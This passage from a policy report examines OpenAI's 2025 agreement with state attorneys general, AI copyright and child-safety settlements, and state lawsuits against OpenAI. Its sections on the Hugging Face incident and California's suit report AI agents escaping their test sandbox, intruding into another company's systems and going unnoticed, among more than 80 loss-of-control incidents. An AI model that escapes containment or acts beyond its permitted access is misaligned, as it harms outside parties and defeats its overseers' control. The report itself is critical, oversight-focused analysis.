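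The nonprofit must also give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a new mission for it, an amendment that weakens the Class N shares, or a headquarters outside California. The 21 days begin only when the notice includes every material fact. Under paragraph 20, the attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense.

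Delaware's Statement of No Objection contains nearly the same promises, often in the same words. The main differences are California's requirements that OpenAI keep both headquarters in the state and give notice of any move, which Delaware had no reason to request. California's document is a contract that both sides signed, while Delaware's is a statement that Jennings issued on condition that OpenAI made its commitments.

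Having two enforcers makes the promises more durable. If one attorney general lost interest, the other could still act, as the states did against Live Nation after the Justice Department settled. Jennings seemed willing to act at the time. Not For Private Gain quotes her as saying that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

### How binding is the agreement?

The MOU has no end date, and under paragraph 27 it ends only if both sides agree in writing. On paper, it therefore lasts longer than a typical 20-year FTC order. Paragraph 24 sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, a state court that can hear contract cases, so the MOU avoids the lack of jurisdiction that defeated the company in *Kokkonen*.

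Enforcing the MOU would still take several steps. If OpenAI never published an annual report, Bonta would have to sue, prove the breach and ask a judge to order publication. OpenAI would risk contempt only if it then disobeyed the judge. Unlike an FTC order, the MOU carries no penalty for the original breach. Ordinary contract damages would be small, because a missing report costs the state almost nothing.

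A consent decree would have shortened this process, since a judge would already have entered the terms as an order. It would also have let outsiders object in court, as the firefighters' union did in Cleveland. OpenAI's critics could only write to the attorneys general. The agreement's claim to legitimacy therefore rests mainly on the two officials' legal authority over charities.

Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are named parties to the MOU, although many clauses describe what the PBC "will" do. A court might hold that the nonprofit promised on behalf of its subsidiaries. If not, the attorney general would have to insist that the nonprofit use its power over the PBC to make it comply.

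Paragraph 8 would be the hardest to enforce, because compliance depends on what directors consider when they make a decision. A director who approved a rushed release to please investors could say they did it for humanity's benefit, and only emails or minutes might show otherwise. Not For Private Gain sensibly suggested that the attorneys general require the SSC to record its reasons for important decisions.

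The notice clause gives the attorney general time to respond to a proposed change, but not the power to veto it. To stop the change, he would have to persuade a court on other grounds, such as a breach of the nonprofit directors' duties. Three weeks is enough time to ask for an emergency order, provided his office has been following events closely.

Paragraph 2 has a larger gap, because it lets the nonprofit's board give up its Class N shares. The nonprofit would then lose its power to appoint the PBC's directors and its approval rights under paragraph 7, including its say over the PBC's mission. Giving up the shares would presumably count as a change of control and require 21 days' notice, though the MOU does not define the term. The main obstacle would probably be that the nonprofit's directors would have to justify the decision under their duties to the charity.

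Both sides could also agree to weaken or end the MOU without anyone else's approval, much as the FTC and Rytr ended Rytr's order. A future attorney general could do so if they thought the MOU harmed California's economy, and the public could not sue to keep it in force. Delaware law leaves direct enforcement of the PBC's mission to shareholders, and *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* drew the criticism that no court had ever held a Delaware PBC liable for neglecting its public purpose.

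Bonta kept more power outside the MOU than it gave him. Paragraph 28 reserves all his rights, so he can still investigate OpenAI and sue it under charity or consumer law. His promise not to object to the restructuring depends, under paragraph 22, on OpenAI having given his office accurate information and left out no material fact.

Some campaigners think OpenAI failed to meet that condition. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta to reopen the deal because of evidence from the Musk trial. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) quotes a member who said OpenAI seemed to have withheld important facts during the review. The coalition also requested an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets. Even if the coalition is right, a court would hesitate to undo the restructuring now, since OpenAI raised $122 billion under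 the new structure in March 2026. The condition is more useful as leverage to renegotiate particular terms.

### The first year, clause by clause

Two groups that had opposed OpenAI's plans have published assessments. Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed each commitment in September. The *OpenAI Report Card*, apparently by the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, marked the deal's first anniversary in October. The table below relies mainly on their evidence but does not always adopt their verdicts. "Unknown" means too little is public to judge, though the attorneys general may know more.

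| Paragraph | Promise | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Headquarters stay in California | Met | OpenAI is still in San Francisco |
| 2, 7 | Nonprofit controls the PBC through Class N shares | Met | It still holds them, and there is no sign that the PBC has bypassed its approval rights |
| 3, 4 | Same mission for both bodies; Charter stays public | Met | No announced change since the restructuring |
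| 8 | Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Disputed | The rule is in the PBC's charter, but critics doubt that OpenAI follows it |
| 9 | SSC has a contractual approval right | Unknown | The contract is private |
| 10 | SSC chair sits only on the nonprofit's board and can attend PBC meetings | Met | Kolter remains chair; how often he attends is not public |
| 11 | SSC can halt releases | Met | It has formally requested two delays |
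| 12 | Continued measures to protect teenagers and others | Disputed | OpenAI has added parental controls and a teen version of ChatGPT; Florida's lawsuit calls its protections inadequate |
| 13 | PBC supplies the nonprofit with staff and resources | Disputed | No sign of dedicated oversight staff |
| 14 | Second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board | Met | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
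| 15 | Most PBC directors are independent | Disputed | Only one is an executive, but several have business ties to OpenAI |
| 16 | Conflict-of-interest policies and three independent committees | Unknown | OpenAI has not confirmed who sits on the committees |
| 17 | Public report at least once a year | Unknown | None seems to have appeared by early December 2026 |
| 18 | Regular meetings with the attorney general | Unknown | Neither side has described any |
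| 19 | 21 days' notice of major changes | Unknown | No known event has required it |
| 21 | Annual training for directors on both boards | Unknown | No public confirmation |

OpenAI has done best on the clauses that outsiders can check, such as those on share ownership and board membership. Most of the clauses where compliance is unknown depend on private contracts or meetings. The MOU lets the attorneys general ask about these but does not require them to tell the public what they learn.

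The best evidence that the SSC has real power comes from the Musk trial. Kolter testified in May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". On many other occasions, the committee held up a release by asking for more data before its final review. He said that nobody had pushed back. Kolter is the person best placed to know, but his sworn testimony doesn't cover which models were involved, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. Two formal requests might mean that the committee is careful, or that it meets little resistance because it seldom asks for much.

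The committee's resources are harder to defend. Its members are all part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. The nonprofit hired its first full-time staff in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that any of them worked on overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit also had not appointed a chief executive.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, and his description is reasonable in that context. But it is odd coming from the nonprofit's chairman, because the MOU gives the nonprofit the final say on safety.

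The *OpenAI Report Card* interprets the MOU as requiring the nonprofit to staff the SSC properly, so it treats the committee's lack of staff as a likely failure to comply. But paragraph 13 only obliges the PBC to supply resources that the nonprofit reasonably requires, and nothing public shows that the PBC has refused a request. More likely, the nonprofit has not asked for enough, which the MOU does not clearly forbid. The attorneys general could still argue that the nonprofit's directors were neglecting their duties.

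The board has changed more visibly. OpenAI had a year to find a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and the OpenAI Foundation announced Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano, a well-known researcher on keeping AI under human control, also joined the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk enough. He added that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

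The *OpenAI Report Card* calls his appointment the bare minimum and suggests that the motive was public relations, because it followed an uproar over OpenAI's safety. Both may be true, but OpenAI had to appoint someone by the deal's deadline, and it chose an expert on the risks that the SSC oversees. The California text is slightly ambiguous, because "at least one current NFP director" ("NFP" is the nonprofit) could mean that someone already on both boards had to leave the PBC's. Under Delaware's summary, OpenAI needs only two directors who are not on the PBC's board, and even the critics accept that it has met the requirement.

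Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still also sit on the PBC's board. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of those nine have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of the six, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July 2026 and run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. If those ties disqualified all six, only three of the nine would be independent and OpenAI would violate paragraph 15. But the same paragraph lets the PBC's board decide who counts as independent, so OpenAI can comply by its own definition.

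The *OpenAI Report Card* makes a related complaint about deals that could enrich OpenAI's leaders. About two months after the MOU, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares. In paragraph 16, OpenAI promised "robust" conflict-of-interest policies for this kind of situation, but outsiders cannot check whether the board followed them because OpenAI has not published the details.

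The missing annual report would help answer many of these questions. The MOU sets no publication date, but the first year ended in late October, so the report looks late, though OpenAI could perhaps argue that it has until the end of 2026. Not For Private Gain wants the report to explain which decisions count as safety decisions, when the SSC has used its powers and what staff it has. The MOU requires none of this detail, and a promotional account of OpenAI's good works might satisfy paragraph 17.

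### The Hugging Face incident as a test of oversight

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had noticed suspicious activity weeks earlier but had not thought they needed to stop the tests. OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face reported the attack.

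Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI made safety decisions at every stage, including how closely to supervise the models and when to resume testing, and that the attorneys general had tried to protect these decisions from commercial pressure. It concludes that OpenAI may have breached paragraph 8. This conclusion goes further than the public evidence. Paragraph 8 governs what directors consider, but employees seem to have made most of these decisions. Bad judgment or poor monitoring would also explain the failure, even if no one put profit first.

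The incident is stronger evidence of weak oversight. The SSC's remit covers model development as well as release, so it could have demanded better supervision of tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did, or whether anyone told it about the earlier warning signs. If the news never reached the PBC's board, Kolter had no automatic right to be told. The committee's two known interventions both concerned planned releases, which it reviews, but a model that causes harm during testing may never reach a release review.

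OpenAI replied that the SSC would oversee its investigation. In August the company said it would add safeguards, slow some training and update its Preparedness Framework, the internal rules it uses to judge dangerous capabilities. The framework dated from April 2025, before the restructuring, and did not mention the SSC's power to halt a release. Paragraph 11 lets the SSC be stricter than those rules, but nothing in the MOU stops OpenAI from loosening them. California's AI safety law, SB 53, is a stronger check, with fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks the safety framework it has published under that law.

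The company has since gone beyond the MOU in one respect. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced that four outside organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The MOU lacks this kind of independent checking, since the experts funded under paragraph 20 review only major corporate changes. But the assessments are voluntary, and the MOU would not prevent OpenAI from ending them.

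Bonta issued a subpoena in September rather than rely on the MOU's regular meetings to find out what had happened. In November he sued the nonprofit and the PBC, accusing OpenAI of giving investigators little more than public information, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). If the accusation is accurate, a right to quarterly meetings is much less useful than it appears when a company wants to hide something.

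### Would nonprofit control survive a stock-market listing?

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork to go public, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Its finance chief told employees in August that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

The nonprofit could keep control after a listing through its Class N shares, much as founders of many listed technology companies do through special shares. OpenAI would also have to describe the nonprofit's powers in its prospectus, and might disclose more about the SSC's contract than it has so far.

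The danger is that investors will pay more for a company whose directors they can choose and whose releases no charity can delay. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights will continue after a listing. OpenAI would need the nonprofit's approval to weaken the Class N shares, and the nonprofit would have to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also serve the company that is going public.

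## What have users, families and authors obtained by settling with AI companies?

California and Delaware could bargain over OpenAI's structure because their attorneys general act for the public. Private plaintiffs sue over their own losses and can usually settle on any terms that suit them. Authors won a $1.5 billion settlement from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and families who blamed chatbots for harm to their children settled privately with Character.AI. Neither group is known to have obtained a lasting rule about how an AI company must build or run its products.

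### The authors' case against Anthropic

In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in federal court in San Francisco. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, two online collections of pirated texts. The authors argued that the company had infringed their copyright both by copying books and by training Claude on them.

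In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train on books they have lawfully bought but may not pirate them, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). In July he let the three authors represent other owners of the pirated books. So by the time the two sides negotiated, the authors had lost much of their training claims, but their piracy claims had become very dangerous for Anthropic.

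For deliberate infringement, a court can award from $750 to $150,000 per work without proof of loss. For the 482,460 books that the settlement eventually covered, the total would be between $362 million and $72 billion. A defeat at trial could have bankrupted Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*. The authors also faced risks, because Anthropic had asked an appeals court to undo the class action and judges sometimes cut very large awards that are out of proportion to the harm. The parties agreed on terms in August 2025, about three months before the trial was due to start.

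Anthropic must pay the $1.5 billion in four instalments, the last by September 2027. The total comes to roughly $3,000 a book, and owners claimed 91.3% of the books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites an estimate of $3,127 for each claimed book after fees and costs. Many authors will receive only half of that, because publishers whose contracts are still in force take the other half. The publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the settlement's list, so its share could be about $21 million.

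### What the judges changed

A class settlement needs a judge's approval because it binds people who did not negotiate it. Alsup declined to approve this one at the first hearing, on 8 September 2025. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) had left the list of books and the claim form for later, so nobody could tell who would be paid or whose claims would end. He also worried about "add-on" law firms taking a share of the money. He gave preliminary approval later that month, after the lawyers had supplied the list and the form, and added a sentence limiting the class to books on the final list, so owners of unlisted books kept their claims.

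Alsup then retired, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín took over. She too balked at first and pressed the authors' lawyers to explain their fees, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. She gave final approval on 20 July 2026, but awarded the lawyers about $101.6 million in fees instead of the $187.5 million they had requested.

Some authors asked the court to make Anthropic delete its models, pay for licences, credit its sources or stop training on scanned books. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) rejected these requests as beyond the scope of the settlement. A judge can refuse to approve a class settlement but cannot add terms to it, so any rule about training had to come from negotiations between the lawyers.

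The settlement compares well in legitimacy with the deals that regulators and companies make out of court. The administrator's notices reached potential owners of 99.5% of the books. The court considered 54 objections and comments, and 350 owners validly opted out. Three law firms outside the authors' lead team filed two appeals over fees in August, and a class member filed a broader appeal that could delay payments to authors. Anthropic must keep paying into the fund in the meantime.

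### Which terms affect future training?

| Term | What it requires or allows | Effect on future training |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction of files | Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment | Removes one source of text, but Anthropic keeps its scanned copies of the same books |
| Release | Authors give up claims over the listed books for conduct up to 25 August 2025 | No licence for later training, so new copying can lead to new claims |
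| Outputs | Authors give up no claims about what Claude writes | They can still sue if it reproduces their books |
| Statement about models | Anthropic states that the pirated collections were not in the training data of its commercial models | None, and Anthropic does not have to delete any model |

The destruction clause is the only part of the settlement that requires Anthropic to do anything other than pay. The company certifies the destruction in writing to the authors' lawyers, and no monitor inspects its computers. The clause also lets Anthropic keep files it is legally required to preserve. That exception could matter because about 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own suits, in which the pirated files may be evidence.

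Anthropic had begun buying and scanning printed books in 2024, before Bartz sued. The settlement does not change that practice and contains no promise to avoid pirated books in future. Copyright law already forbids piracy, but without a decree to enforce, the next plaintiff would have to bring a new case.

The settlement's wider effect comes from its price of $3,000 a book, far more than it costs to buy and scan a second-hand copy. Andrews's *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion* describes the deal as a warning to companies that don't keep track of where their data comes from. The warning is weaker for books whose copyright wasn't registered in time, because the settlement excluded them and American law generally doesn't allow statutory damages for them. The settlement also sets no legal precedent, so another judge could still decide that training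 on lawfully bought books is illegal.

### The suits over harm to young people

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters that play fictional heroes, celebrities or therapists. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Her complaint alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). She also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders.

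In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The ruling removed the companies' best chance of ending the case early and brought discovery closer. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York filed similar suits.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The Florida court dismissed her case that October. The companies have not published the terms, so outsiders don't know how much they paid or whether they promised to change anything.

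There is some evidence that the companies made no safety promise that anyone besides the families could enforce. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general told a court that Character.AI's limits on minors were "not compulsory", according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The families might have obtained a confidential promise, but only they could enforce it, and other parents could not find out whether the company had broken it.

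OpenAI is still fighting its best-known case of this kind. Matthew and Maria Raine sued it in a California state court on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which they say encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him hide them. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, some over the deaths of adults.

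### What the companies changed while families were suing them

Character.AI and OpenAI both announced new protections soon after they were sued. The companies announced all the changes in the table before the January 2026 settlements, and no public settlement required any of them.

| Lawsuit | Change the company announced | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia sues Character.AI, October 2024 | Messages pointing users to a suicide helpline, and stricter content limits for minors | Less than a week |
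| Two Texas families sue Character.AI, December 2024 | A separate model for teenagers, with parental controls to follow | Three days |
| The Raines sue OpenAI, August 2025 | Parental controls, which became available in late September | One week |
| Three more families sue Character.AI, September 2025 | An end to open-ended chat for users under 18, by 25 November | Six weeks |

The dates suggest, but don't prove, that the lawsuits mattered. Character.AI must have started work on its separate model before the Texas families sued, because the three days between the lawsuit and the announcement were too few to train and test one. The lawsuit may only have determined when the company announced the model.

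The end of open-ended chat was the most drastic change, and it had several possible causes. California had enacted a law on companion chatbots about two weeks earlier, and US senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before. Character.AI attributed its decision to news reports and questions from regulators, and called its steps "more conservative than our peers" (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The families probably influenced those reporters and regulators, because their complaints had made disturbing conversations public.

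The Raines asked the court to order age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. OpenAI has since introduced parental controls and software that estimates a user's age, but it can weaken either one as long as it obeys the law. The audits are therefore the most valuable remaining request, since they would show whether the protections worked and whether OpenAI had kept them.

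### What happened when Character.AI went bankrupt

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Such requests are normal in bankruptcy because buyers pay more for a business without its former owner's debts and lawsuits.

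The bankruptcy also put the company's voluntary protections at risk. Two days after the filing, the 40 attorneys general warned that a buyer could reverse the limits on minors, and set nine conditions for any sale. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's standard sale contract included none of them. Judge Brendan Shannon had meanwhile indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules.

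The states had more success with privacy. They and the Justice Department's bankruptcy office persuaded the court to order the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman. The department pointed out that Character.AI's privacy policy was "ambiguous" about selling chats, while its chatbot told users that their conversations would stay confidential (Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The department chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert. Her job is to advise the judge about a sale, and she has no role in supervising how the buyer treats teenagers afterwards, although Oregon's attorney general called her a court-appointed monitor, according to Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*.

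In mid-November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day earlier, as its opening bidder. The company offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. A coalition that had grown to 42 attorneys general objected. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or delete data when users asked, and it could pass the data on, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

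The coalition asked the judge to reject Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder and to keep children's chats out of any sale. It also asked that the sale exclude models trained on sensitive data, citing the FTC orders that made Everalbum and WW destroy such models. Shannon accepted the bidder but made Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

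Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid for the app, brand and models worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Shannon still has to approve both deals, at a hearing due on 7 and 8 December 2026.

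The winning bid excludes the accounts of users under 18 and any data associated with them (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). This is probably due largely to the states, which had demanded that children's chats be left out. But some children will have given a false age when they signed up, and their chats could be sold with the adults'. The buyer also gets the models, which Character.AI has said it trains on users' conversations. As Jones points out, deleting a chat does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

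Excluding old accounts also doesn't stop the new owner from letting teenagers back into open-ended chat. Character.AI says Smirks and Pangs is committed to its safety standards, but that is only a statement of intent. Keeping those standards takes experienced staff, and Disney plans to hire most of them. California's chatbot law will bind the new owner, but it mostly requires safeguards such as break reminders and a procedure for users who mention suicide, and it does not ban open-ended chat for minors.

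A safety clause in the family settlements might not have survived the sale either, because a buyer in bankruptcy can usually decline to take on contracts it doesn't want. But it would at least have given the families something specific to defend before the judge. The families could also have asked for a clause binding any buyer of the app, like the tobacco settlement's clause on cigarette brands. The buyer would have to ask the bankruptcy court to override such a clause, and the court might agree.

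### Why a family may take money and silence

A family that accepts a confidential payment may be making a sensible choice. Suppose it has a 40% chance of winning $10 million at trial, and each side would spend $1 million on the case. The family would gain $3 million on average after costs, so any higher offer is worth considering. The company would lose $5 million on average, including its costs, so it should be willing to pay up to that much to settle. If secrecy would save it another $2 million by discouraging later suits, it can offer up to $7 million.

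Now suppose the family also wants a safety feature that would cost the company $3 million in lost business. The most the company would pay falls to $4 million with secrecy and $2 million without it. A public deal that included the feature would fail, because $2 million is less than the family could expect from a trial. The family would in effect pay for the feature, although nearly all of the benefit would go to other people's children.

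Lawyers also have an incentive to seek money rather than safety changes, because they usually take a percentage of the money and would earn nothing from a parental control. A trial would also expose a dead child's private messages to strangers. A family that won a safety promise would have to watch the company for years and pay for another lawsuit if the company broke it. An attorney general's office is much better equipped to enforce such a promise.

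Some parents also want to change the industry. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Parents can reasonably seek both compensation in court and rules from legislators, provided their settlements do not stop them from speaking.

### How insurance and repeat suits can change conduct

A company can hide a settlement from the public, but it normally has to tell its insurer. An insurer that has paid for one death will want to estimate the risk of another, and it can raise the premium, require age checks or refuse to cover chatbots at all. The *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers asked American regulators in late 2025 for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. A company without cover has to pay claims itself, which gives it a direct reason to be careful if it has enough money to lose.

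Insurance works best for harms that are frequent enough for insurers to price. It helps much less with a rare catastrophe, because an insurer never pays more than the policy limit. Insurers therefore have good reason to ask about teenagers and self-harm, but less reason to ask whether a lab could lose control of a model.

Repeat suits can have a similar effect. A family's settlement releases only that family's claims, and its lawyers can apply what they learned to the next case. Two groups that had worked on Garcia's suit also brought the seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025. In the example above, a company that faces one lawsuit may reject a $3 million safety feature. If the feature would prevent two similar lawsuits, each with an expected cost of $5 million, the company would save $7 million by adding it, even if no settlement required it.

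This pressure will take time to reach Character.AI's buyer. If the judge approves the sale, Smirks and Pangs will take over the app largely free of the old claims, and families could sue the buyer only over harm that happens after the sale.

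## What are states and campaigners asking courts to order?

A state attorney general has reason to insist on changes that protect everyone, while a family can reasonably settle for a confidential payment. By mid-November 2026, ten states were suing OpenAI, and a group of nonprofits was suing OpenAI and four of its competitors. Any of these cases could lead to a decree requiring safety measures.

| Case | Main legal claims | What the plaintiffs want | Stage |
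|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June | Deceptive and unfair trade practices, product liability, negligence, public nuisance | No new models without independent safeguards; no minors on ChatGPT; penalties and damages | In state court; Florida requested a temporary injunction on 28 September |
| Eight other states, 14 October | Deception about ChatGPT's safety | The remedies of state consumer law, chiefly penalties and injunctions | Complaints filed |
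| Public Citizen and other nonprofits, 12 November | California's unfair competition law | A halt to further development of the most advanced models at five companies | Complaint filed in San Francisco |
| California, 16 November | Unfair competition law and public nuisance | An order to stop the unlawful practices and abate the nuisance; penalties, restitution and surrender of profits | Complaint filed in San Francisco Superior Court |

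### ChatGPT as a dangerous product

Florida sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally. The state's *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) has ten counts. Four rely on Florida's consumer-protection statute, five on negligence, product liability and fraud, and the last on public nuisance, the claim that conduct unreasonably harms the public. The state alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while the chatbot gave users advice on self-harm and violence.

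The orders Florida requested in June were fairly conventional. OpenAI would have to stop the practices described in the complaint, warn users of the risks, and get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13. It could also owe up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. None of this would have prevented OpenAI from building a new model.

Florida asked for much more in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It sought a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the state also objects to the chatbot's use of the first person and its tendency to prolong conversations. Florida's lawyers argued that OpenAI's leaders had themselves endorsed such limits and had "asked the government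 to tie them to the mast."

That is a good line but a weak legal argument, because an executive can support a slowdown for every lab without agreeing to one for his own alone. The request to restrict development also goes well beyond most of the June complaint, which is about a product that Floridians use. The complaint does accuse OpenAI of offering ChatGPT "without adequate safety testing", so a judge could plausibly require tests before a new version reaches Florida. An order about experimental models in California that no customer has used would be much harder to justify.

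Temporary injunctions are hard to get. When Musk asked for one against OpenAI, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called his request "extraordinary and rarely granted", partly because the judge would have had to rule on limited evidence. Florida has an advantage over Musk because it sues for the public and has no competing AI company that would benefit.

The eight states that sued on 14 October focused on ChatGPT's users, alleging that the chatbot encouraged paranoia, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

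State suits about teenagers and chatbots are the most likely to produce a familiar kind of settlement, because state lawyers can copy terms from their earlier deals with tobacco, e-cigarette and social media companies about teenagers. The states also don't need a court to accept a new theory of AI risk, since a company that makes false safety claims about any product can be liable for deception. But such a settlement would probably not cover the testing of unreleased models.

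### California's case over loss of control

California is the only state of the ten whose lawsuit is mainly about how OpenAI develops its models. Attorney General Bonta sued both the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the public benefit corporation. He argues in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the July attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. He says OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models to test what they could do and put them in an environment it knew to be flawed, and that its staff then missed signs that agents had escaped.

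Bonta presents the attack as part of a pattern. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). These numbers matter more to the claim that OpenAI misled the public about how well it supervised its tests than to any estimate of the harm the agents did, since an incident could be anything from a brief escape to a serious intrusion.

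The unfair competition claim covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To prove fraudulent practices, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people, but it doesn't have to find a customer who relied on them and lost money. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models under strict control with constant oversight. Its Preparedness Framework called for continuous, robust monitoring, which Bonta says the company never put in place, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). A judge could compare those promises with OpenAI's internal records without deciding how safe an AI model ought to be.

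The nuisance claim is more ambitious. Bonta argues that governments, businesses and ordinary users should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from OpenAI's experiments. If he wins, a judge can order OpenAI to abate the nuisance, which means removing the danger, not just paying for past damage.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, offered him limited help. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But it covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nuisance law could also get him a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which would go further than SB 53's fines.

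The civil penalties could be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size or enormous, depending on how a court counts violations. Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000. If it decided that both had deceived a million Californians and counted each person as a violation, they could owe $5 billion. California courts have some freedom in how they count. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, largely by counting individual misleading communications.

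OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson told Boone that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions.

The problem is probably widespread. Johnson reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or just instruct the models to behave. But this is a poor defence to either of Bonta's claims, because a factory that pollutes a river is still liable if the factories upstream pollute it too, and other labs' failures would not make OpenAI's statements true.

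OpenAI's complaint is stronger as an argument about the remedy. An order that slowed only OpenAI's testing could help a less careful competitor overtake it. The company seems to prefer rules that bind its rivals too. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it asked the state in August to add requirements to SB 53. Other states may also sue over the same events. Attorneys general had already warned the company on 4 August that it might have broken state and federal law (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026).

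### Why Bonta did not sue on the 2025 agreement

Neither of California's claims is for breach of the MOU that Bonta's office signed with the nonprofit in October 2025. He kept all his other powers when he signed it, so he could sue without relying on it. Under general law, he can also seek penalties and does not have to prove what OpenAI's directors had in mind, which paragraph 8 of the MOU would require.

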